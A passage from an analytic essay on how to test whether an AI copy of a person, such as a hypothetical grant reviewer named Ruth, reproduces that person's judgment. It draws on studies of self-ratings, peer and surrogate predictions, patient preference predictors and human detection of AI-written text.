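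ASPECT was also biased towards desirable traits. It rated the employees 1.69 points more precise, 0.99 points more expressive and 0.40 points less aggressive than they rated themselves. Part of the bias came from a rule that scored a trait as absent when the model found no examples of it, so an employee with no angry messages got a 1 for "I tend to snap at people when I get annoyed". Employees often agreed with such scores, but anyone whose messages lacked examples of the trait would have received the same ones. The data also contributed, because people edit and organise what they write at work and therefore look more orderly than they feel.

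### Revising one's view of oneself

The employees then reviewed the traits one by one, comparing the two scores and reading the excerpts supporting ASPECT's. Shang and colleagues classified 411 of these reviews. In 141, the employee agreed with ASPECT from the start. In 142 they rejected its score and defended their own, in 31 they adopted its score, in 42 they chose a score in between, and in 55 they reached no clear decision. (The paper elsewhere gives 99 for the compromises, but only 42 fits the total.) Employees revised their self-rating in about 18 per cent of reviews. When the scores differed and the employee reached a decision, they kept their own score about two-thirds of the time.

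Some revisions look like real corrections. One employee concluded from the excerpts that they had underestimated how much they talk. Another had given themselves the lowest score for ingratiation, which they took to mean sycophancy. After reading their own routine compliments, they raised their score to a 2 or 3, still below the 4 that ASPECT had given them. People may therefore assess themselves better when they can look at a record of what they did.

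Moving a self-rating towards ASPECT's score does not always make it more accurate, though. One employee who read excerpts from their clear, structured messages said they "would bump myself up". That may have corrected an overly harsh self-rating, or the employee may have been flattered by the output of a system that overrated nearly everyone on this dimension. Some excerpts were also unreliable because the model attributed other people's remarks to the employee.

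Employees also had good reasons to reject scores. The model took sarcasm literally, and it missed the small talk before recording began. One employee objected to a high score for dominating conversations, saying that any teammate would look dominant in the same meetings. A stranger reading the transcripts could not easily have known that, but a colleague who attended the meetings might have.

Shang and colleagues therefore used the employees' judgments to learn where the system succeeds and fails and what a good match would mean to its users, rather than as ground truth. They cite research showing that self-assessments are noisy and biased, and they noticed that some employees rated an ideal self, while ASPECT had data only on their behaviour at work. But they hold that only the person represented can decide whether a profile is socially appropriate. In the terms used for Ruth, the employee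 is the authority on endorsement but only one fallible source of evidence about accuracy.

### Choosing between unlabelled replies

In the last part of the study, the employees judged replies without knowing how the system had produced them. Shang and colleagues wrote ten workplace situations, such as a colleague questioning one's approach or a last-minute schedule change, and filled in names and tools from each employee's work. For each situation, the employee saw three replies in random order. The model wrote one from the situation alone, one with a description of the employee's style based on their self-ratings, and one with a description based on ASPECT's profile. The employees ranked the replies and rated from 1 to 5 how well each matched them, which produced 600 ratings.

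| Basis of the reply | Ranked first | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ASPECT's profile | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| The situation alone | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| The employee's self-ratings | 25.0% | 2.95 |

The employees preferred the replies based on ASPECT's profile to those based on their self-ratings, and the difference was statistically significant. The profile-based replies had only a small lead over the generic replies, which was significant in the ratings but not in the rankings. The replies based on self-ratings did no better than the generic ones, which used no information about the employees. This fits the research on experts' judgment policies, in which people often described poorly how much weight they gave to different factors.

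However, the comparison was slightly uneven because the prompt for ASPECT's replies also included excerpts of things the employee had said, while the prompt based on self-ratings included no examples. The excerpts may have improved the replies more than the inferred scores did, perhaps by supplying a familiar phrase. Shang and colleagues treat excerpts and scores as parts of one method, which is reasonable for a product but doesn't show what caused the preference.

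People also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Nine of the 20 strongly preferred the replies based on ASPECT's profile, two strongly preferred those based on their self-ratings, and nine had weak or mixed preferences. One employee disliked replies that were personal in the wrong way, and compared them to a mask moulded badly to one's face, which is less comfortable than a cheap Halloween mask that isn't made to fit. Someone like this may rate a nearly right copy lower than a generic one, so a low rating could mean that the copy is either nearly right or far off. Another employee chose replies that seemed the "safe" or "corporate thing to do", which suggests they were judging what one ought to say at work.

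Blinding removed the influence of the label, but the ratings still did not measure accuracy, because the situations were hypothetical and there was no real reply to compare with the three. No employee saw a reply based on a colleague's profile, so it is unclear whether employees liked the replies for sounding like them personally or for sounding like people at their organisation.

### Copies that improve on the original

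Some developers try to make a copy that is better than the person. In *AI Twin*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a "better me" for people learning English, which rephrases what the learner says in more fluent English and speaks it in a clone of the learner's voice. They tested it with 20 adults and measured how engaged the learners felt rather than how faithful the copy was, because it was meant to speak better English than they did. Similarly, in *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) let people talk to an aged version of themselves and measured, among other things, how connected they felt to their future selves.

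*Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people believed in an AI copy of themselves. The 180 participants first spent about nine minutes comforting a chatbot that played a friend in need. The researchers then built "self-clones" of 120 of them. Each clone played a wiser future version of the participant and imitated how that person talked, and half the clones also imitated how the person gave support. The other 60 participants talked to a chatbot that played a counsellor.

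Sixty-four of the 120 participants gave their self-clone a believability score of 3 or more, and the rest gave it a 1 or a 2. Comments suggest that some of the doubters had a low opinion of themselves and found the clone too kind or too wise. One wrote, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person." Others stopped believing in the clone when it didn't know about events in their lives, but that is weak evidence of whether it would give the same advice they would.

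Participants who found their clone more believable also tended to feel more engaged (a correlation of 0.72). Believable clones may be more engaging, or people who enjoy a conversation may be more willing to believe in the clone. Across all participants, self-clones were no more engaging than the counsellor. They were more engaging only when the researchers excluded everyone who had found the clone unbelievable, which favours the clones because it removes the people least likely to have enjoyed them. Returning participants gave similar scores three months later, so novelty probably does not explain the results, but consistent ratings can still be inaccurate.

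The clones sometimes picked up habits that were not in their training data, such as new words or emoticons, and participants often responded well to these departures from how they themselves wrote.

Mental health professionals treat how closely a clone resembles its user as a choice. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 professionals and 6 potential users to distinguish a clone that mirrors the user from a variant of them. A mirror might reinforce a depressed person's harsh view of themselves, so a designer may have good reason to make the clone less faithful.

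This makes fidelity ratings hard to interpret, because people may rate a copy partly on how well it matches who they would like to be. Ruth might give her highest rating to a copy without her habit of marking down unknown universities. A reviewer with a low opinion of himself might instead mark down a fairer copy because it seems too good to be him. Since the error can go either way, the foundation cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating. For each decision, it should at least ask reviewers both whether they would have made it and whether they would want the copy to make it. Ruth could then say that she wants the fairer verdict but would not have given it herself. Her answer to the first question would still depend on how well she knows her own habits.

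### Executives who approved their own copies

Some business leaders already put AI copies of themselves to work based on their own approval. Sarah Kessler describes several cases in The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications to help him draft texts. He was so impressed by how well it captured his thinking and writing that he opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before bringing a matter to him. In describing this decision, Kessler mentions no comparison between the agent's answers and answers Allaire had given independently.

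Allaire's approval is some evidence that the agent reproduces his judgment, because he has used it for his own drafts and would probably notice crude errors. He sees each of those drafts and can fix a bad one before anyone else reads it. But when an employee asks the agent whether a project is worth proposing and drops the idea after a discouraging answer, Allaire may never hear of it. As an easy check, he could take a sample of the questions that do reach him and write his own answers before looking at what the agent told the employees.

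Owners may also have a stake in liking their copies. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, liked his double enough to become an adviser to Delphi, the company whose tool he used to make it. A copy will also sound more familiar to its owner the more of the owner's words it contains, whether or not it decides as the owner would. Adam Dorrell, chief executive of the software company CustomerGauge, trained his double on about two million words and recalls thinking "this is like magic".

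How much this matters depends on what the copy is for. YourTango's *Boss Created An AI Version Of Himself* (2026) reports that Klarna's marketing chief made a replica of himself that employees could vent to about budget cuts. A copy can serve that purpose without reproducing his judgment. The AI versions of Harvard Business School professors that advise students on start-ups draw on the school's research as well as each professor's expertise, which may improve the advice but make it less like what the professor would have said.

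Users' reactions to an AI copy can't replace a check of how faithful it is. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at the school, offered students meetings with his AI double and found that they wanted to meet him instead. They might have preferred this even if the double had been a perfect copy.

### A delayed, blind self-test

A stricter test would ask people to pick their own work from an AI imitation, but such studies are hard to find. The closest research uses software to judge imitations of individual writers. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave language models samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what a new text should cover, then used two authorship-recognition programs to judge whether the result could be that person's work. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) also used computed similarity, and found that one model sometimes reused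 a writer's text when it was supposed to imitate the style. Neither method shows whether the writers would have mistaken the imitations for their own work.

Ruth's foundation could test this by choosing 60 proposals that she reviewed more than a year ago, keeping her reviews of them out of everything the copy uses, and having the copy review the same proposals. Someone would then remove dates and formatting from both sets of reviews and check that the copy had not lifted sentences from her other reviews, since she would rightly recognise those as hers. Ruth would see the two reviews of each proposal side by side, without labels, and try to pick her own.

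A year should be long enough for Ruth to forget most of what she wrote, though, as with the retest, a longer delay gives her more time to change her mind. Some proposals stay memorable much longer, so she should say before each pair whether she remembers the case, and the foundation should count the remembered pairs separately. To check whether her views have changed, she could decide the same proposals again in a later session, without seeing either review. If she picked the copy's review mainly where her verdict changed, the copy's judgment may resemble her current judgment.

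If the reviews kept their original wording, the test would mostly measure style. To test judgment, an editor could reduce each review to a verdict and a plain list of reasons, listing "underpowered" and "small sample" as the same reason. The editor would then drop pairs with matching verdicts and reasons, because Ruth would have nothing to choose between. The remaining pairs would test whether she notices where the copy's judgment differs from hers.

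The foundation would also need to know how well Ruth recognises her own reviews in general. It could include pairs that contain her review and a colleague's review of the same proposal. If she picks out her own in 54 of 60 such pairs but in only 33 of 60 pairs with the copy, the copy's reviews are much harder to tell from hers than the colleague's are. If she also picks out her own in only 33 of the pairs with the colleague, she cannot reliably recognise her reviews in this form, and her failure to spot the copy is little evidence of how closely it resembles her.

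She might also pick the copy's review well over half the time, which would suggest that the copy is closer to her idea of herself than her own record is. The foundation could test this by adapting Epley and Whitchurch's morphed faces. It would make several variants of an old review, some slightly more generous and some slightly harsher, and ask her which one she wrote. If she kept choosing the generous ones, the foundation would know the direction of her error and roughly its size.

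People without an archive like Ruth's could create one. The employees in the ASPECT study, for instance, could have written their own reply to each of the ten situations and tried some months later to pick it out from among the AI's replies.

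## How well relatives, friends and colleagues know a person's judgment

Ruth's colleagues have less reason than she does to want the copy to look fair or clever, but they also know less about her thoughts and feelings. The psychologist Simine Vazire describes this trade-off in the self-other knowledge asymmetry model. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Vazire predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, while others judge them better on traits that people care a great deal about having, such as intelligence. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire explains that people have so much at stake in judging their own personality that their motives distort what they see, though not always in their favor.

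To test the model, Vazire asked 165 people to rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. The participants then took behavioural tests, and Vazire compared the ratings with the results. The participants were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, and their friends were the best judges of their intellect. On traits that anyone can see, such as talkativeness, participants, friends and strangers did about equally well.

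Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire adds that people who knew the participants well often rated them more favourably than they rated themselves. These ratings were still informative, because the cleverest people got the highest ones. The self-ratings were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and had almost no relationship to reality. If Ruth's colleagues are similar, they might be too generous to any copy of her but still be able to say which of two copies is closer to her. The foundation would therefore learn more by asking them to compare copies than to score one.

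Vazire studied traits, so applying the model to Ruth's decisions is an extrapolation. Ruth cares whether she treats unknown universities fairly, and her verdicts show whether she does, so her colleagues should be better judges of this than she is. How she weighs sample size against novelty is harder to see and reflects little on her character, so she should know more about it than they do. But the model only compares her accuracy with theirs. The research on experts' policies suggests that Ruth may describe her own weights badly, and her colleagues could still do worse.

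Peers have also done well in studies of everyday behaviour. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues in which acquaintances predicted people's behaviour, including their assertiveness in a laboratory, better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl recorded snippets of people's daily lives over four days and found close friends and relatives about as accurate as the people themselves. Each side often knew something the other did not, which is a reason to ask both.

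### Closeness, contact and job performance

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) provides the largest body of evidence on peers, combining 263 samples covering 44,178 people. One of its analyses compared people's ratings of their own personality with ratings by others. For conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dependable, how well the two agreed depended on the rater's relationship to the person.

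| Who rated the person | Correlation with the person's self-rating |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.46 |
| Roommate | 0.44 |
| Friend | 0.38 |
| Parent | 0.36 |
| Casual acquaintance | 0.24 |
| Work colleague | 0.18 |
| Stranger | 0.13 |

Colleagues' ratings of a person were only slightly closer to the person's own than strangers' ratings were, even though colleagues may see more of the person in a working week than anyone else does. Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters more than the amount of contact, because people tell a spouse or close friend about thoughts and worries that they keep from a colleague. This was especially true of traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability.

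These correlations measure agreement with the self-rating, which may itself be wrong. Connelly and Ones therefore also compared how well the two kinds of rating predicted job performance and academic achievement. Conscientiousness as rated by another person correlated with job performance at 0.29, compared with 0.20 for self-ratings, after a correction for the unreliability of performance measures. The correlation with academic achievement was 0.41 for others' ratings and 0.25 or 0.18 for self-ratings, depending on which earlier review supplied the figure. Adding a self-rating to another person's rating raised the correlation with job performance only from 0.29 to 0.31.

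The job-performance figure for others' ratings comes from 1,190 people in seven samples, while the figure for self-ratings comes from more than 200 samples. But *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits* (Oh, Wang and Mount, 2011), a separate meta-analysis, reached the same conclusion.

Colleagues might have this advantage only because they see people at work. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* tested this with 291 raters of 97 people. Even ratings by acquaintances who knew the person only outside work predicted work performance better than the person's self-ratings did. So Ruth's friends may have noticed things about her that bear on her reviewing, though they have never read one of her reviews.

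However, how well someone works differs from what they decide. A colleague could know that Ruth is thorough and reliable without knowing whether she would fund the replication study led by a big consortium. Performance scores also often come from supervisors, who may have heard the same things about a person as the colleagues who rated that person's character. Connelly and Ones excluded cases in which one supervisor supplied both ratings, but this does not remove the effect of a shared reputation.

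### A computer model compared with friends and spouses

In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell tested whether a computer could predict a person's personality more accurately than their friends could. More than 86,000 Facebook users had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire, and the researchers built a statistical model that predicted their scores from the pages they had "liked". For some users, friends or relatives had filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. The model's predictions correlated with the users' self-ratings at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for the human judgments. The model needed about ten likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse.

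The comparison gave the model an advantage because accuracy was measured against users' self-ratings, and the model had been trained on thousands of other users to predict self-ratings from likes. The friends had simply described someone they knew, on a shorter questionnaire. A friend who correctly saw that a user was less tidy than he believed would have been marked as less accurate for saying so. Youyou and colleagues partly answered this objection by looking at outcomes beyond personality, such as substance use and political attitudes, which the model also predicted better than the friends did.

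Later work suggests that 0.56 was unusually high. In a 2018 meta-analysis of predictions from social media data, Azucar, Marengo and Settanni found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait. All of these models placed people on five broad scales rather than making decisions as a particular user would. Two reviewers with identical scores on all five scales could still disagree about half the proposals they read.

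### Relatives who predict a patient's treatment choices

Medicine offers the closest test of whether people can predict the decisions of someone they know. When a patient can no longer decide, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. To measure how accurate relatives are, researchers describe hypothetical situations, such as a severe stroke, to healthy people or patients who can still decide, and ask whether they would want a given treatment. Separately, a relative predicts what the person will answer.

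Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the relatives and other surrogates predicted the patient's treatment preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Wish I Knew* that surrogates may still be more accurate than physicians.

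Meier and colleagues also ran a newer test with 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over, who predicted how important their partners considered eleven aspects of the end of life, such as not dying alone. On a four-point scale, they matched their partner's exact answer for an average of 5.1 of the eleven. If they had to predict only whether their partner considered something important, the average rose to 8.6. They also predicted three medical treatment decisions and got an average of 1.9 right. More than 80 per cent had said they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who felt surer were more accurate, but the group as a whole was too confident.

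Nearly 95 per cent of the respondents wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely ever to regain the capacity to decide. Someone who predicted that answer for everybody would have been right nearly 95 per cent of the time, yet the partners' accuracy was no higher than 81 per cent on any question. Some of the gap may come from partners who answered "don't know". Even so, knowing someone for decades can be less useful than knowing what most people want. The foundation should check whether Ruth's colleagues predict her verdicts more accurately than someone who always predicts her usual one.

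*On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* found that talking about the subject beforehand made people more confident that they were deciding rightly for their partner, but no more likely to decide according to what they thought the partner wanted. A colleague who has often discussed reviewing with Ruth might likewise be more confident in their opinion of the copy without being a better judge of it.

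### Mistaking one's own wishes for someone else's

Surrogates often assume that the patient wants what they would want themselves, an error psychologists call projection. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) measured projection in 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Saudi Arabia. Each person sorted 47 statements about the end of life by importance, then sorted them again as they thought their relative would.

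The predictions correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking and at only 0.42 with the relative's. Relatives tend to have similar views, which explains part of the 0.42. When Hammami and colleagues controlled for the predictor's own ranking, the correlation fell to 0.26. They estimated that 38 per cent of the apparent accuracy came from shared background.

The participants were nevertheless confident, rating their confidence at an average of 3.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. Married couples were the most confident, but siblings did better on some measures. When participants predicted which treatment outcomes the other person would find acceptable, siblings were right 67 per cent of the time, spouses 55 per cent, and parents and children 35 per cent. The participants were mostly healthy and had an average age of 35, so few had had a pressing reason to discuss these questions.

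Projection is hard to notice because it often gives the right answer. Suppose two of Ruth's colleagues, Omar and Lena, each decide 100 old proposals themselves and then predict what Ruth decided. Omar agrees with Ruth on 80 of the proposals and always predicts his own verdict, so he gets 80 right. Lena agrees with Ruth on only 60. She predicts that Ruth disagreed with her on 25 proposals and is right about 20 of these, so she gets 75 right in total.

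Omar has the higher score, but he has shown only that his taste is similar to Ruth's. He would probably find a copy very convincing if it decided like him rather than like her. Lena has a sense of where Ruth's judgment differs from her own, so she has a better chance of noticing when the copy gets those differences wrong. The foundation can only distinguish Omar's case from Lena's if it collects their own verdicts as well as their predictions of Ruth's.

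People may not be able to set their own views aside completely, even when told to. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put aside their own. The study also suggests that some errors come from differences in how people feel about risk, rather than from misreading what the partner wants. A cautious colleague might understand Ruth's reasons for backing an ambitious trial and still predict that she would reject it.

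### Programs that predict a patient's choices

Because relatives make so many errors, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would use surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex, to estimate what a patient wants. Critics objected that a prediction based on other people's preferences does not respect the patient as an individual. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient. They have continued to defend this "digital psychological twin".

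As of their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had doubted that such a system would work soon, had meanwhile helped build a simpler one. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added more detailed information on the person's preferences. All three predicted the answer better than the person's partner did, with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy.

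That is less impressive than it sounds. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which comes from the same Swiss survey, 63 per cent of people wanted resuscitation, so a program that always predicted "yes" would have been right about that often. The best model improved on this by perhaps seven or eight percentage points. The result is better evidence of how hard the question is, for partners and programs alike, than of whether a program can capture one person's values. It also doesn't show how well a language model would do with a patient's own writing, because the researchers used conventional statistical learning on survey data.

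Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) did use a language model in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, though with only 15 people. The participants, all aged 40 or over, told the system which activities and goals of care mattered to them and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided in each whether they wanted resuscitation. They saw the system's recommendation only after deciding. The recommendation took account of their stated preferences and their feedback from the previous round.

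Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the system in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. In nine of those 65, however, the participant had chosen the opposite before seeing the recommendation, so the system had predicted 56 of the 75 original choices, or 75 per cent. A rule that used no information about the participants would have matched 53 choices, or 71 per cent, by recommending resuscitation in the two situations with the better outlook and advising against it in the other three.

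The nine changes of mind could mean that the system helped people think, or that they were persuaded by its fluent reasons. Either way, the 86.7 per cent figure, like the agreement figures for twins on simulated dates, partly measures whether people accept a judgment they are shown, rather than whether the system predicted the one they would have made. Ruth's colleagues should therefore write down what they expect her to decide before they read the copy's review.

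No relatives made predictions in Sim and colleagues' study, so it cannot show whether the system predicted better than the participants' families would have. Earp and colleagues suggest tests on hypothetical cases and also studies of people close to losing the capacity to decide. Researchers could record these people's preferences shortly before the loss and, where possible, ask about them again after recovery.

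### Knowing the person and knowing the field

The foundation's choice of judges is like choosing between a relative who knows the patient and a doctor who knows the treatment. The people who know Ruth best may know nothing about epidemiology, and an excellent epidemiologist may never have met her.

Ruth's husband could notice that the copy is too deferential to famous scientists, or that it recommends a gamble that would worry her badly. He might know that her failed trial still makes her wary of optimistic recruitment plans. But if the copy objects to the way a proposal adjusts for missing data, he cannot tell whether the objection is sound or whether Ruth would make it, so he would have to judge by the tone.

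An epidemiologist who has never met Ruth could catch errors that no competent reviewer would make. For example, if a trial assigns whole villages to a treatment, 2,000 patients in ten villages provide much less information than 2,000 patients assigned one by one. A copy that praised the sample size would be making a mistake that Ruth almost certainly wouldn't. But the epidemiologist can only judge whether the review is good. They would approve of a competent but generic review, and might mark down an accurate copy for reproducing one of Ruth's mistakes.

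If a proposal has a fatal technical flaw, every good reviewer will reject it, so an outside expert can say with some confidence what Ruth would do. When competent reviewers disagree, expertise helps little, because the answer depends on what is particular to her. These are also the cases where a copy most needs to capture what distinguishes her from other reviewers. An outside expert who had read fifty of her reviews could judge these cases better, even without knowing her.

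Colleagues who have sat on panels with Ruth can follow a technical argument and have seen which arguments persuade her. They should still judge particular decisions rather than say whether the copy is "harsh" or "fair" in general, because people often mean different things by such words. Connelly and Ones describe a study in which McCrae and colleagues interviewed couples about items where a person's self-rating differed from their spouse's rating of them. Usually, the two had understood the question differently or were thinking of different occasions.

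### Affection, narrow acquaintance and shared mistakes

A judge's feelings about the target can distort even careful ratings. People choose flattering versions of their friends' faces, and some may be unwilling to say anything bad about a friend's character. Connelly and Ones found that even people who knew someone well differed a good deal in how agreeable they rated that person, perhaps because their ratings depended on how much they liked the person. A colleague who is fond of Ruth might reject an accurate copy for being unkind to applicants, while a colleague whose proposal she turned down might think the same copy captures her perfectly.

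Colleagues may also mistake how someone behaves in one role for what they are like in general. School principals' and interviewers' ratings of students' extraversion predicted academic achievement well, but ratings by friends and classmates did not. Connelly and Ones suggest that the principals and interviewers were partly seeing ambition, because a student who is lively in front of a principal may be trying to get ahead. A colleague who knows Ruth only from panel meetings sees her argue for verdicts in front of others, while the copy may have learned from reviews she wrote alone, where she could be more doubtful. Ratings by people who knew someone in the past can also be out of date, which may be why parents agreed less with their children's self-ratings than spouses did with each other's.

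The obvious remedy is to ask more people. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0.3, a single judge has a reliability of 0.3, and ten judges together have one of 3 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.81. Connelly and Ones estimate that reaching 0.80 takes five raters when the traits are the easiest to judge and the raters are the best placed to judge them, and nine or ten in more typical cases. Two or three of Ruth's colleagues would be too few to meet this standard.

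But averaging only removes errors that differ from one judge to the next. Connelly and Ones found that strangers agreed with one another about a person considerably more than they agreed with the person's self-rating, and they note that such agreement can come from a shared stereotype. Ruth's colleagues may all remember the meeting where she called a consortium a waste of money, and conclude that she rejects every consortium. Ten of them might then agree that a copy that funds some consortia is nothing like her, even if her files show that she has funded four in ten. The formula would still give their judgment a high reliability score, because it measures only whether they agree.

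A blind test would not correct this mistake, because colleagues would still pick out the review that funds a consortium as the fake. The foundation could include people who know Ruth from different settings and don't talk to one another, such as a former student, a co-author and a member of another foundation's panel, since they are less likely to have picked up the same story. It could also ask all of them to predict some of her held-out choices, and give less weight to anyone who does no better than a simple rule.

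## How well readers tell genuine text from forged text

Readers who have never met Ruth have not heard her colleagues' stories about her, so they cannot share her colleagues' mistakes. If they see some of her old reviews and then a new pair, one by her and one by the copy, they can look for her habits, such as opening with the weakest point. They can also ignore Ruth and look for signs that a machine wrote one of the two, which is often easier because text from language models has recognizable patterns whoever they imitate.

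A judge who looks for signs of machine writing can pick out Ruth's real review without learning anything about her. Such a judge would reject an AI copy that matched all her verdicts but overused the word "crucial", and would accept any other human reviewer's work as hers. Most research on forged text tests how well readers recognise machine writing.

### Taking fluent text for the genuine item

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested whether readers could tell poems by ten well-known poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, from AI imitations. ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, wrote five short poems in the style of each poet. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 participants each read five real poems and five imitations of one poet, and correctly judged whether a poem was real or AI-generated about 46 per cent of the time, compared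 with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A shortfall of four points over more than 16,000 judgments is unlikely to be due to chance. The participants probably noticed a real difference between the poems and drew the wrong conclusion from it. They complained more often that the real poems made no sense than that the generated ones did, and the poem they most often took for a machine's was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". They seem to have expected poets to write more clearly than machines.

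In a second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and originality. Those who knew nothing about who wrote the poems rated the imitations higher on average. But people who believed a human had written the poems rated them higher than people who believed a machine had, regardless of who actually wrote them. Readers comparing reviews might therefore favour the one by Ruth's copy when the reviews are unlabelled, because it is easier to read, but mark it down when they know a machine wrote it.

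About 90 per cent of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. Davis (2024) shows in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that they missed a strong pattern, since nearly all the imitations had a regular metre and simple rhymes, even when the poet rarely wrote that way. Davis proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule gets about 88 per cent of the poems right. Davis devised it after seeing them, which inflates that figure, but it also correctly classified 85 per cent of 702 poems in an anthology.

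The imitations were also poor. Davis found that, apart from the Shakespearean sonnets, none resembled the poets' characteristic styles. The participants' failure to reject them is therefore weak evidence of how good an imitation must be to fool someone who knows the poet. One supposed imitation of Chaucer quoted the actual opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, so anyone who recognised it as Chaucer's would have been marked wrong.

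Davis expects that readers would have done very well after seeing five examples of each kind. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested the effect of feedback on 254 Czech speakers. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, continued passages from a wide range of Czech texts. Participants saw its continuation next to the real one, each about 100 words long, and chose the one they thought was human. Those told after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1 per cent correct, and the rest averaged 55.4 per cent.

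The participants found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70 per cent of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Without feedback, their odds of answering correctly were almost eight times higher when they found the human text easier to read. Practice with feedback weakened this false assumption but did not remove it, as the odds were still more than three times higher.

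Participants without feedback also did worst when they felt most confident, scoring below 50 per cent. The foundation should therefore let its readers practise on labelled pairs left out of the test, and should not give more weight to the readers who sound most confident.

### What good detectors notice

Long experience can help much more than a short practice session. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles. Half came from publications such as The New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote the other half to matching titles. Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. In the first batch of 60 articles, they labelled 57 per cent of GPT-4o's articles as AI, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The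 other five often wrote or edited with language models. They identified 93 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the human ones, without any training or feedback.

The five then judged four more batches, including articles that a model had paraphrased or written to avoid detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once.

In just over half of their written explanations, they mentioned vocabulary, such as the models' frequent use of "testament" and "crucial". In about a third, they mentioned sentence patterns, such as constant lists of three. The less experienced judges also looked at vocabulary but suspected any fancy word. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true. The five good judges noticed different things. One looked for stock names, since an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 per cent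 of GPT-4o's articles, and another considered whether quotations sounded like speech. Because they made different mistakes, a vote could correct individual errors.

Nine people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues found one excellent judge first, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Milička and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between how often people used AI and how well they detected its text. The two results may be compatible, because Milička's Czech participants reported how often they used AI for any purpose, whereas Russell's good judges worked closely with AI prose. Russell's judges also read whole articles, which offer more clues than 100 words.

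Knowing the subject seems to matter less. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, both medical and humanities experts recognised essays by ChatGPT, largely from language and style, whether or not they knew the content. The foundation might do as well with an experienced editor as with an epidemiologist when looking for the machine-written review.

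Telling genuine text from forged text becomes harder when people write with AI. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters could also classify a text as a mixture of human and AI writing. Of 30 purely human texts, they called 12 mixtures and attributed 13 to AI. If Ruth sometimes lets a language model polish her comments, readers looking for signs of AI could reject her genuine reviews.

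Readers who are good at detecting AI text also have to keep up with new models. During the experiments, OpenAI released o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Russell and colleagues used it for their last two batches. Four of the five judges did about as well as before. The fifth had caught at least 26 of the 30 AI articles in every earlier batch, but caught only 5 in the first o1-pro batch and none of the 30 in the second, which were written to evade detection. This judge treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

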